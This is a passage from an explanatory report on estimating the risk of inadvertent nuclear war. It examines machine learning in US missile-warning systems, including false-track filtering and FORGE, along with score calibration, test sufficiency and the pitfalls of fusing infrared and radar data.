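Barrett and colleagues tried to include these missing steps in a model of inadvertent war, in which a government wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Their fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that can produce a failure, starts with a false sign of attack on either the American or the Russian side. For war to follow, officers must take the sign seriously enough to consult the leader, who must then decide to launch. The model multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results. For example, one serious alarm a year, a 3 percent chance that it reaches the leader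 and a one-in-three chance of a launch would give a risk of 1 percent a year.

They also included nuclear terrorism that a government mistakes for an attack by the other state, though it contributed little. The main inputs are below. The crisis rate comes from an earlier estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One clear case, in 1962, in 50 years |
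| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Evaluation conferences, each country | 43 to 255 a year | Marsh's data |
| Threat assessment conferences, each country | None or two a year | Marsh's data |
| Chance that a consulted leader launches, calm period | Averages one in three | One case without a launch, in 1995 |
| Chance that a consulted leader launches, crisis | Averages one in two | No cases |

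Because so many inputs were uncertain, Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from these ranges. The results here come from their June 2013 preprint, where they warn that the published version differs significantly. The median risk was 0.9 percent a year and the mean was 2 percent, with 90 percent of the results between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that no leader would launch on a false alarm in a calm period, the median fell to 0.3 percent, the mean to 1 percent, and the 90 percent range to between 0.001 and 5 percent.

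The first range is equivalent to between one war in 5,000 years and one in 14 years, which is too wide to show whether the risk is tolerable. Comparing the two versions is more useful. If leaders would consider launching in calm periods, those periods contribute about half the risk, because they last so much longer than crises.

The estimate of how likely a leader is to launch has an especially weak basis. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the available cases. If a leader has faced *n* alarms and never launched, this method gives an average launch probability of 1/(n + 2). The only case is the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives a probability of one in three, but Boris Yeltsin's part in it is disputed. Removing that case would raise the estimate to one in two, because the model would then have no example of a leader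 deciding not to launch.

They compared their results with the historical record and with an earlier estimate. No such war occurred from 1975 to 2012, the 37 years in which they assumed the same basic procedures were in use. That is reason to reject a risk above 8 percent a year, but it does little to distinguish between lower risks. A risk of 2 percent a year would have given a 47 percent chance of 37 years without such a war, and a risk of 0.1 percent would have given a 96 percent chance. Their median was also close to Hellman's estimate of roughly 1 percent a year for the failure of nuclear deterrence from all causes, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because they took their crisis rate from him.

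### Later estimates

Later researchers have been more cautious about giving a number. Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, mapped many more ways a war could begin but did not estimate their probabilities, which they said would need more detailed analysis than one paper could provide. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States did not appear to have a method it used consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

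Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, also thinks a detailed analysis needs much more research, but argues that a simple one is already informative. He judged that one month of the 1962 crisis probably carried more than a tenth of the risk of a 66-year period, which would make that month nearly 90 times as dangerous as the average for the other months. This ratio is close to the hundredfold change in the worked example, but it rests on a judgement about all routes to war and cannot be checked by counting attacks.

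### How much can the models tell anyone?

The most basic objection is that nobody knows the prior probability of an attack. There has never been a nuclear missile attack on a nuclear-armed state, so estimates rely on analogies and judgement. Defenders of modelling can reply that decisions about warning systems already depend on a prior, even if nobody writes it down. Some conclusions also hold for a wide range of priors. For example, a warning is more likely to be false than true whenever false warnings are more frequent than detected attacks, as has surely been the case in peacetime.

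Secrecy is a more practical problem. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. When they reran their model with lower rates, the estimated risk fell, but proportionally less than the number of alarms. This was partly because fewer alarms meant fewer examples of officers stopping one, which raised the estimated chance that the next would reach the leader. A government could replace the old counts with current ones, but outsiders could not check the result. Outsiders know even less about Russia's system, which Barrett and colleagues assumed works much like the American one. If Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, this assumption overstates the risk for the Soviet years.

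The models also treat most events as unrelated. Coincidences are more likely in a crisis, because both sides move their forces and everyone watches more closely. Borning describes the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when the US military headquarters in Europe received four alarming reports: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack.

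Dependence can also reduce the danger. Marsh points out that once officers have identified one alarm as false, a second may confirm that the equipment is faulty. A model could include both effects, but the public record contains too few cases to estimate how strong each one is.

### What do near misses show?

*What Are the Odds* (2018) asks whether the world survived the Cold War because deterrence made war very unlikely or mainly because of good luck. People who study false alarms have a similar disagreement. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, a safety engineer with almost 40 years' experience attributes the absence of any loss mostly to very conservative design. On this view, the alerts of 1979 and 1980 were successful tests of the safeguards. Borning, who worried about computer errors, agreed, for much the same reason as Hart and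 Goldwater, that the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles.

The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, warns of a chain reaction in which one side goes on alert after a false alarm, the other side responds, and that response seems to confirm the alarm. None of the known American alerts set off such a chain reaction, but that does not show how the other side would react to an alert during a crisis.

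A near miss is evidence both that something went wrong and that something stopped it. How reassuring it is depends on what counts as a test. If the six threat assessment conferences were independent tests, all passed, Barrett and colleagues' method would give an average estimate of one in eight for the failure rate. A rate as high as one in three would still be consistent with the record. If all 999 evaluation conferences were tests, the upper limit would be only about 0.3 percent per conference, but hardly any of them came close to a decision about war.

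The circumstances of the six conferences matter more than the number. All six took place when no Soviet attack seemed likely, so officers had good reason to look for another explanation. Borning thought that officers in a crisis would be less ready to blame a computer and that short decision times would worsen their judgement. He could therefore hold his view of the American alerts and still be seriously concerned about the next one. When he wrote in 1987, there was no publicly known case of the American and Soviet systems operating with both sides on high alert.

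## What does machine learning do in missile warning today?

The worked example of base rates imagined software that removed 80 percent of false attack warnings. An American project also claims an 80 percent cut, but in false tracks, which are series of detections that software has wrongly joined into the path of a missile. Software and operators reject nearly all false tracks before anyone considers whether an attack is under way, so the two figures measure different things.

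Machine learning could help pick faint missile plumes out of the background, separate real tracks from false ones, and combine data from many sensors. The table lists the main American projects that the government or its contractors have described publicly. China has revealed little about what it has in service, although its military researchers publish papers on combining sensor data.

| Project | Purpose | Status in October 2026 |
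|---|---|---|
| FORGE, a new ground system | Process data from all the warning satellites | One squadron accepted its processing software in September 2025; the maker says it includes machine learning |
| False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning | Separate real missile tracks from false ones | Planned for use in 2025; no public confirmation that it entered service |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Combine sensor data with intelligence reports | Proposals were due on 24 September 2026 |
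| Machine learning aboard satellites | Analyse data in orbit | Feasibility studies |

### The false-track filter

In 2022 Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's satellites and ground systems, held a staff competition for ideas that could quickly improve existing equipment. False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning won from a field of more than 80 entries (Kane, *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*). Anita McCorvey, whose team maintains the warning satellites' systems, proposed it, and Northrop Grumman developed the software. The budget was $5.4 million (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*).

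The filter examines tracks rather than images. A track is a possible flight path, which the existing SBIRS software builds by joining detections from successive images. The filter calculates dozens of features of the track, such as speed and altitude, and compares them with patterns learned from archived real and false tracks. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET that shape is another feature. A rocket climbs and accelerates, while a glint on a cloud usually does neither. A classifier of this kind typically gives each track a score, and engineers choose the cut-off below which a track counts as false. Kane compares the idea to a spam filter.

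Because the filter runs after the existing processing, it can only remove tracks, not recover a missile that was too faint to exceed the detection threshold. But it could indirectly help detect faint missiles by making a lower threshold practical. Stengel pointed out that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. If a filter removes four out of five false tracks, engineers could lower the threshold until there were five times as many, and operators would have no more of them to review than before. The benefit would then be fewer missed launches rather than fewer false alarms.

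Accounts differ on what happens to a track that the filter rejects. Kane and Sodders write that the filter would reduce the number of false events presented to operators. Stengel described a more cautious system that marks a doubtful track but still shows it to an operator, who decides. If the filter wrongly hides a real missile's track, the operator never sees the missile unless another sensor detects it. If it only marks the track, the operator can correct the error, but has just as many tracks to look at and may learn to trust the mark without checking.

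It isn't clear whether anyone is using the filter. The Space Force expected to accept it for operations by the end of March 2025, but neither the service nor Northrop Grumman appears to have announced its acceptance. Space Systems Command did accept an SBIRS project called S2E2 on 25 April 2025, but that project supplied mobile ground stations, not the filter. *Ground Systems*, a Northrop Grumman web page, calls the filter a "concept", but the page is probably out of date because it describes satellite deployments in 2025 as still to come. The filter may have entered service without an announcement, or the Space Force may have delayed it or moved the work into another programme.

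### What an 80 percent cut means

The Space Force says there are about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. It also says a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks showed that machine learning could remove 80 percent of the false ones "without discarding any real-world events". Reim reports the same reduction for Northrop Grumman's algorithms in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, but the company's own web page gives 70 percent. Nobody outside the project has published a test of either figure.

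Cutting false tracks by 80 percent would leave 240 for each real one, and cutting them by 70 percent would leave 360. In both cases, a track picked at random would almost certainly be false.

The figure of 1,200 is hard to interpret. The Space Force says its staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month. If there were 1,200 false events for every real one, only about five of those would be real. But SBIRS detected at least 300 missiles in 2014, about 25 a month, and Hayes says operators at Buckley now typically see six or more a shift. The 1,200 and 6,500 figures therefore probably count different things. The 1,200 may include tracks that software already removes before an operator sees them, or "real event" may mean something narrower than any missile launch. Until the Space Force explains its terms, nobody can calculate how much work the filter would save.

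The size of the cut also does not show how many real launches the filter discards. One filter could remove 80 percent of false tracks and lose one real missile in 10,000, while another removed the same share and lost one in 50. The Space Force says its study discarded no real events, but the value of that result depends on how the team ran the test. Engineers can always avoid discarding real tracks in a given collection by setting the cut-off just below the lowest-scoring real track. A fair test uses tracks that were not used to train the filter or choose the cut-off. Neither Kane nor Sodders reports whether the team did this.

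Even if a filter reliably removed 80 percent of false tracks, false attack warnings would not fall by 80 percent, because later checks already stop most false tracks. The filter would most easily reject tracks that people would reject anyway, such as those with impossible speeds. It would be most likely to miss the tracks that look most like missiles, which are also the most likely to deceive an officer. The filter would not have helped in the American alerts of 1979 and 1980 either, because the false missiles came from computers further along the chain.

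The filter therefore mainly saves time and operators' attention. McCorvey argues that warning data are worthless if they arrive late, and that operators should have less to read before making the final decision. These are good reasons to use a filter for theatre warning, but weaker reasons to expect fewer nuclear false alarms.

### FORGE

Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) is a much larger programme that will take over processing data from American warning satellites. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* lists four parts: a framework on which the other software runs, the data processing, a system for commanding the satellites, and ground stations. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who manages the programme, told her that the older ground system could not process all the data expected from satellites in lower orbits.

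Most of FORGE appears to be ordinary software. Raytheon helped develop the framework, and SpaceWar's *Raytheon Intelligence and Space Releases Latest Increment of FORGE Data Framework* (2022) lists features such as scalability, visualization and protection against cyberattack. These let operators handle more data more safely, but they don't require machine learning, and neither does combining infrared observations into track reports. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says a separate element of missile defence already combines these observations, and describes its function without mentioning machine learning.

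The evidence for machine learning concerns the data-processing software, which the company SciTec developed. In a press release, SciTec (2025) quotes Matt McHugh, its senior technical adviser on FORGE, as saying the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack". McHugh also says it makes the system much more sensitive, so it can detect more and stealthier threats sooner and track them longer. He doesn't say which steps use machine learning, what data SciTec trained it on or how many false alarms it produces.

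Two official accounts of the same software do not mention machine learning. Space Systems Command describes "advanced applications" for processing infrared data, and Space Operations Command, whose units use the system, promises more accuracy at a faster pace. Intelligence Community News' *SciTec wins US Space Force FORGE contract* lists algorithms, signal processing, user interfaces and data communications as part of the work. SciTec could provide any of these with conventional methods. McHugh's statement is specific enough that the software probably uses some machine learning, but "throughout the stack" is the maker's description of its own product.

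The effect of machine learning would depend on where SciTec uses it. A model that sorts finished tracks can discard a missile that earlier software found. A model that performs the first detection can also prevent a faint plume from becoming a track, or mark background as a detection. Academic researchers train neural networks for a similar task, finding small, dim targets in infrared images, and often report the share of pixels that their software wrongly marks. Even a rate of one in a million would produce 86,400 false detections a day on the million-pixel sensor imagined earlier, and later software would have to reject them.

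The 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the processing software on 23 September 2025. The centre where FORGE first entered use provides battlespace awareness and technical intelligence on regional events. Sodders wrote before that acceptance that FORGE would begin to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron's round-the-clock warning mission, which officials describe as "no-fail", by early 2027. The squadron with the most demanding warning job was therefore due to get the system last, which gives engineers time to find faults in less critical use. SciTec's parent company has since said that FORGE can also take data from a wide-field-of-view satellite launched in 2022, according to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*.

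### A tool to combine many sources

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, invited companies to offer a tool more ambitious than either project. It would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the call for proposals, says existing tools struggle to distinguish objects that are close together and to track emerging threats.

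The tool must display new data or make them available within five seconds of receiving them, and preferably within two. It must give its alerts confidence scores, explain its reasoning and record where the data came from. That record would help officers make the kind of check that showed the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false, and a single score without it would make such a check harder.

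The call specifies both displays that operators can read and direct links to "automated command-and-control (C2) workflows", so alerts could go to people or machines. An analyst could take part in each decision, a person could supervise and intervene, or the process could run automatically. The call covers space and missile threats in general and does not assign the tool to the strategic warning system. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places it among efforts to help missile defenders, who have to decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. Automating a response in missile defense is very different from automating one in a nuclear command post.

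Companies must first demonstrate their tools in an unclassified test environment, so early demonstrations will presumably use little or no real warning data. The call favors companies that can generate or use synthetic data and can test their models against representative operational cases. It sets no maximum rate for false alarms or missed detections.

### Processing aboard satellites

Satellites already do some processing in orbit, and DSP satellites did it without machine learning. The new Tracking Layer satellites are more capable. L3Harris (2023), which makes some of them, says their sensors and "advanced algorithms" detect and track threats and combine the data, but it doesn't call the algorithms machine learning.

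Machine learning in orbit is at an earlier stage. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025), a call for research, asks for studies of whether satellites could carry "onboard edge intelligence", software that analyses sensor data on the satellite itself. The first phase, which precedes any prototype, consists of work such as literature reviews, modelling and simulation.

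A satellite that sends only finished tracks needs a smaller data link and can warn sooner. It can pass a track directly to the next satellite as the missile leaves its view. But if it deletes the raw images, engineers can't examine them after a false alarm, and may have as much trouble finding the cause as Soviet investigators had in 1983. Designers could reduce the problem by storing recent images aboard and sending them down later. The network may also arrive later than planned. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) found that the Pentagon was overestimating the readiness of important parts, including the spacecraft.

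### How much of a priority is it?

Senior officials, including STRATCOM's commander in testimony to Congress, have expressed strong interest in AI for these missions. In describing its programme for interceptors in space, Space Systems Command says missile defences and space-based tracking "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence".

In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. They said some nuclear work continues, such as on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

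These views are compatible if the officials are describing a goal and the analysts are describing current work. But even if nuclear AI is a low priority, machine learning can reach strategic warning through a programme that nobody classifies as nuclear, because the same infrared satellites serve theatre warning, missile defence and nuclear command. FORGE could become an example when the 2nd Space Warning Squadron begins to use it.

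### Training for an attack that has never happened

A model learns from past examples what missiles and false tracks look like. In missile warning, the sensors, the missiles and the circumstances can all change. This distribution shift can make the model's error rate in use very different from its error rate in tests.

Northrop Grumman trained its filter on archived SBIRS tracks. From a low orbit, a stationary fire appears to drift, and a filter trained only on SBIRS tracks might mistake that drift for flight. Engineers can retrain the filter, but a new type of satellite starts with no archived tracks to train it on.

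New missiles create the opposite risk. Stengel said developers would have to add foreign weapons to the training scenarios as countries modify or introduce them. Until then, a missile that accelerates or turns in an unfamiliar way may get a low score because it doesn't resemble earlier ones. Intelligence about a weapon under development can help, but it may be wrong, and the weapon's first use could be in a war.

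The hardest and most important case is a large nuclear attack, for which no real data exist. Satellites have recorded many test launches, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran have provided many examples of theatre missiles. None of these shows hundreds of long-range missiles rising together while explosions, fires and damaged communications disrupt the sensors. Developers of strategic warning software therefore have to rely on simulations of such an attack.

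Simulation is already common in related work. Inknowvation, a database of research awards, describes a project to use machine learning to remove objects that pose no threat from missile-defence radar data. The contractor, TSC, demonstrated its method on a substitute problem and then planned to test it on measured and simulated data. Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*, reports that the Pentagon's chief weapons tester has warned about gaps in the simulations needed to assess new missile defences. The tester said the agency responsible had struggled to keep up with more sophisticated missiles. The warning concerned interceptors such as the planned Next Generation Interceptor, but the same problem would be just as serious for a simulation used to train warning software.

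A simulation also includes only what its designers thought of. If Soviet engineers had trained a model in 1982 on simulated launches and ordinary clouds, it might still have failed in September 1983, when sunlight reflected off high clouds. A model trained on simulated attacks may also give an especially high score to another simulated attack. The test scenario that entered NORAD's live displays in November 1979 would probably have received a very high score from such a model. An adversary trying to deceive a model can look for inputs that its training data do not cover.

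### When 99 percent means 8 percent

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Nine in ten of the tracks that a calibrated model scores at 90 percent are real. A model can rank tracks accurately from most to least suspicious and still be badly calibrated. Neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers. They may also do so for unfamiliar inputs, since many have no reliable way to detect that an input is unlike anything in their training data.

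The mix of examples in training can also distort the scores. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of real and false tracks, so that it has enough real ones to learn from, and 99 of every 100 tracks it scores at 99 percent are real. If they then use it where false tracks are 1,200 times as common as real ones, there will be about 1,200 false tracks with that score for every 99 real ones, so only about 8 percent will be real.

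Engineers can correct this if they know how common real tracks are in operation. They can also adjust the scores using examples that were not used to train the model. Both corrections work only while conditions resemble those examples. During a war, launches may become hundreds of times as frequent within a day, so a score that was correct the day before would be too low. The score would be too high if a change in season or sensor brought more false tracks.

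The tool in the Defense Innovation Unit's project would score alerts using intelligence reports as well as sensor data, so officers would need to know what a score includes to use it correctly. If a report of rising tension has already increased an alert's score, an officer who raises it further because of the same tension would count that evidence twice. An inflated score could also mislead language models that advise leaders, if they receive it without an explanation.

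### How much testing would be enough?

If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system with error rate *p* has a (1 − p)^n chance of making no errors in *n* trials, and that chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 independent trials with no errors show, at that confidence level, that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million error-free trials.

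The false-track study's total of 100,000 tracks is a poor measure of how often the filter misses missiles, because only the real tracks test whether it discards them. If the study had one real track for every 1,200 false ones, the Space Force's ratio, it had about 83. Under the rule, discarding none of those 83 would be consistent with losing up to 3.6 percent of real missiles, or about one in 28. The team may well have included many more real tracks from the archive, which would make the result much stronger, but the Space Force has not published the number.

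| Real tracks tested, none discarded | Highest loss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 83 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

At the 2014 rate of 300 to 400 missiles a year, SBIRS would take seven to ten years to observe 3,000 real launches. Recent wars have made launches much more frequent, but many involve the same few types of missile from the same regions. Nearly identical launches are not independent trials, and several tracks from one launch certainly aren't. Counting them as independent when applying the rule of three makes the system look better tested than it is.

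False attack warnings are even harder to test for. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system produces fewer than one per century, engineers would need to run it for about 300 years without one. Simulations can provide millions of trials in much less time, but they can put an upper limit on the error rate only for the conditions they simulate. They are still useful for finding faults, because a single failure in a realistic simulation shows that something needs repair.

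Frequent updates leave each version of the software with a shorter track record. SciTec says it can now deliver improvements to FORGE continuously, and the Defense Innovation Unit favours tools with automated retraining and deployment. This helps engineers respond to new missiles and sensors. But a retrained model can make errors that its predecessor did not, so the old version's years of good performance are only partial evidence of how the new one will perform.

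## Does combining sensors make a warning more reliable?

Data fusion combines measurements or judgements from several sensors into one estimate, which usually makes a missile's track more accurate. Whether it also makes an attack warning more reliable depends on what engineers combine and whether officers can still check one kind of sensor against another.

### Raw measurements, tracks and judgements

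Fusion can happen at three levels. At the lowest level, software combines raw measurements. A radar measures an object's range and two angles, while an infrared sensor measures only the two angles. The software uses all five numbers in one calculation to update a single track. This method uses more information than the other two, but all the data have to reach one place and the sensors' clocks have to be synchronized.

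At the next level, each sensor system builds its own tracks, and software merges those that seem to belong to the same object. *On BMD Target Tracking* (Serakos, 2014) describes both methods for US Navy ships that defend against ballistic missiles.

At the highest level, each system separately assesses whether there is an attack, and a person or program then combines the assessments. Dual phenomenology, which requires both infrared and radar to confirm an attack, is a strict rule for combining them.

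### Matching the measurements

Before software can combine measurements, it has to identify which ones belong together, a step called association. In Serakos's method, the program rates how well each new measurement fits each existing track and how plausible it is that the measurement starts a new track instead. It then picks the set of matches with the highest total value. A track's score rises when a measurement joins it and falls when none does. The program confirms tracks that score above a threshold and deletes those that score too low.

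A wrong match can stop the software from dropping a false track. If a glint, a fire and a piece of space debris happen to lie near the path the software predicts, each raises the track's score. Adding sensors gives the software more evidence about real missiles, but also more unrelated readings that it could join by mistake.

The opposite mistake is to treat two measurements of one missile as two objects. *On Universal Sensor Registration* (2018) describes how misaligned sensors cause this, producing a second, "ghost" track. STRATCOM's instruction covers a similar error, called a double release, in which a station reports one missile under two track numbers. According to Hayes, the station must immediately cancel one of the messages and report the valid missile by voice. An extra track may matter little in a regional attack, but duplicate tracks would make a small false alarm look more like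 a real attack. Stanislav Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because it showed so few missiles.

### Aligning clocks and positions

Ghost tracks often begin with small errors in time or position. *Radar networks* (2020), a review of the field, lists unsynchronised clocks among the causes. A warhead moving at seven kilometres per second travels 700 metres in a tenth of a second. A satellite 36,000 kilometres up that points 0.01 degrees off target misplaces a launch by about six kilometres. Converting one sensor's coordinates into another's adds a further bias, though *Topics in Mitigating Radar Bias* (Serakos, Gray and Youssef, 2008) shows that engineers can correct for it.

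With only two sensors, software can align one with the other but cannot establish the true position of either. *On Universal Sensor Registration* shows that establishing true positions takes at least three sensors. Two sensors may therefore agree closely after alignment and still both give the wrong position for the missile.

On 25 February 1991, a clock error kept a Patriot missile-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from engaging an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer lost a little precision whenever it converted the time from one number format to another, and after about 100 hours of running, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), this shifted the area where the radar looked for the Scud by 687 metres.

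The Army had received Israeli data showing the drift two weeks before the attack on Dhahran. It warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack. The failure involved only one radar, but a similar clock error between two sensors would separate their tracks by a similar distance.

### Weighting the estimates

Software normally gives more weight to the sensor that it believes is more accurate. If two sensors' errors are independent, the best combined estimate is:

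x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their errors. Suppose the infrared estimate of a missile's distance from some reference point is 100 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre, and the radar estimate is 110 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 3. The formula gives 101 kilometres. But if the infrared standard deviation is really 9 kilometres, the combined estimate should be 109.

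A sensor that understates its error also makes the combined estimate hard to correct later. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that the combined estimate's stated error is then too small as well, so the software gives too little weight to new measurements that contradict the estimate.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The weighting formula assumes that the two estimates are independent. *State Estimation* (2026) shows that if software combines an estimate with an exact copy, the stated variance halves even though the copy adds no information. Two computers that keep exchanging and combining estimates in this way can report smaller and smaller variances without any new measurements.

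Shared evidence is often harder to spot than a duplicated report. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that two data streams may rely on the same map or prior estimate, or that one may already include measurements from the other. Infrared satellites can also produce tracks that share data. Each satellite measures only the direction to a missile, so locating the missile takes at least two. If software pairs satellite A with B, and then A with C, both resulting tracks contain A's errors.

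A method called covariance intersection avoids false precision by combining estimates without assuming they are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates it with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. The ordinary formula, which assumes independence, gives a combined variance of one half, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. If the estimates are independent, covariance intersection is less accurate than the ordinary formula. Serakos notes that one source of correlation, random disturbances to the missile's motion, is negligible while a missile coasts through space, so engineers don't always need such a cautious method.

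Double counting does more harm when people combine judgements about an attack. If the odds of an attack are one to 10,000 before a satellite report, and such a report is 100 times as likely during an attack as otherwise, the report raises the odds to one to 100, or about a 1 percent chance. An officer who sees the same report again in an intelligence summary and counts it twice would put the odds at even, a 50 percent chance. STRATCOM's computers discard duplicate messages, but they would not recognise the same evidence rewritten in a summary.

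### When both sensors are wrong together

Marsh's estimate that two false alarms would rarely coincide depends heavily on the assumption that they are independent. For example, suppose an infrared system and a radar each give a false alarm in one of every 1,000 monitoring periods. If their errors are independent, both will give one in the same period only once in a million periods.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both. The NRC, the American nuclear-power regulator, describes a simple way to calculate such common-cause failures, the beta-factor model. If *p* is each sensor's false-alarm probability and *β* is the share with a common cause, then:

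P(both) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The second is 0.00095 squared, or about 0.9 in a million. Both sensors therefore give a false alarm together in about 51 of every million watches, about 50 times as often as they would if they were independent.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Watches with two false alarms, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
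| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |

Shared causes of false alarms limit how much better sensors help. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer in each of two sensors, false alarms from both at once would become a hundred times rarer with independent sensors, but only about ten times rarer if 5 percent of each sensor's false alarms still had a cause that triggered both. No government has published the actual percentage.

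Few natural events cause false alarms in both satellites and radars. Shared computers are a more likely cause, as NORAD found in 1979, and a program that fuses the two kinds of data adds another shared system. Space weather can also prevent radars from checking satellite warnings. Zhang's *Solar fury blinds China’s stealth-detecting radar, inspiring cosmic early warning network* reports that a massive solar storm temporarily disabled a Chinese long-range radar that can detect ballistic missiles. Energetic particles from such a storm might also produce false infrared signals while the radar is unable to check them.

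### How one score can hide a missing confirmation

Under dual phenomenology, officers need to know whether the infrared sensors and the radars each detected an attack, which a fused score doesn't show. In Serakos's method, software keeps a radar score and an infrared score for each track and adds them. If a track needs a total of 10, it can pass with six points from each sensor, or with 11 from infrared and none from radar. An officer who sees only the total can't distinguish confirmation by two sensors from a very strong reading by one. This ambiguity may be acceptable for aiming an interceptor, which is the purpose of Serakos's paper.

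In the earlier example of two independent sensors, suppose one in 100 of each sensor's false alarms is strong enough to pass the fused threshold alone. The fused system would then produce about 21 false confirmations per million watches, compared with one under a rule that requires both sensors. In 20 of those 21 cases, only one sensor would have raised an alarm.

Machine learning can make the problem harder to notice, because the model learns for itself how much to rely on each input. A model may depend on the input that is easiest to use and neglect the others, which *MSCR* (2026) calls modality dominance.

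An extreme case comes from medicine. Khan, Islam and Iqbal (2026), in *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier*, tested software that uses two neural networks to classify heart recordings as normal or abnormal. One network analyses the sound wave and the other a spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies. Together they scored 0.9412 on new recordings, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Blanking out the spectrogram changed the score by only 0.00005, even though the spectrogram network held 72 percent of the model's parameters and scored 0.9303 when trained alone.

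So the combined score looked excellent even though one of the two networks contributed almost nothing. This failure did not appear in the same tests on two other sets of recordings, and heart sounds are very different from missiles, so the study shows only that the failure is possible.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues planted a strong artificial clue in one of the inputs, and the model came to rely on that input. If the infrared plumes in simulated attacks are too clean, a missile-warning model trained on them could similarly learn to ignore radar. It could still score highly in similar simulations, but testers would find the problem if they removed each sensor's data in turn.

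The mathematical argument for fused scores is strong. If engineers knew exactly how often every combination of readings occurs with and without an attack, the best possible rule would combine all the readings into one score. Requiring both sensors to detect an attack also means missing more attacks. If each sensor independently detects 90 percent of them, both detect only 81 percent. But nobody has infrared and radar data from a large nuclear attack, or good data on how often the two kinds of sensor are wrong together. The accuracy of a fused score depends on its assumptions about those missing data, whereas officers can apply a two-sensor rule without estimating them.

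### When one sensor tells the other where to look

Sensors can also lose some of their independence before their data are fused. A satellite report can give a radar a location to search and a description of the expected target, which engineers call cueing. A radar searching a small area can detect a missile sooner and farther away than one searching the whole sky. Missile defences use cueing. Serakos describes a ship that receives a track from another ship, and an interceptor whose infrared sensor points where the ship's radar directs it.

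The drawback is that the second detection now partly depends on the first. Software may accept a weaker echo where a missile is expected, and operators may be more willing to believe it. Suppose a false satellite report raises the radar's chance of a false detection from one in 1,000 to one in 20. Both sensors will then be wrong in about 50 of every million watches, nearly the same as with a 5 percent common cause, even though they share no equipment.

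The Patriot's software confirmed targets in a similar way. After a first detection, it calculated where a Scud should appear next, and GAO writes that finding an object there confirmed it was a Scud. This is a sensible way to follow a real missile, but a radar given a false cue might find a satellite or debris in the predicted area instead. Even without a cue, an American radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile in October 1979.

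A wrong cue can also make the radar search the wrong place and miss a missile. Officers might then take the empty result as evidence that the satellite's report was false.

A radar detection without a cue is therefore stronger confirmation than a cued one. A cued detection still adds a lot of evidence if the radar follows the object for several minutes and measures a range and speed that only a missile heading for the country would have.

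### Does China require two separate confirmations?

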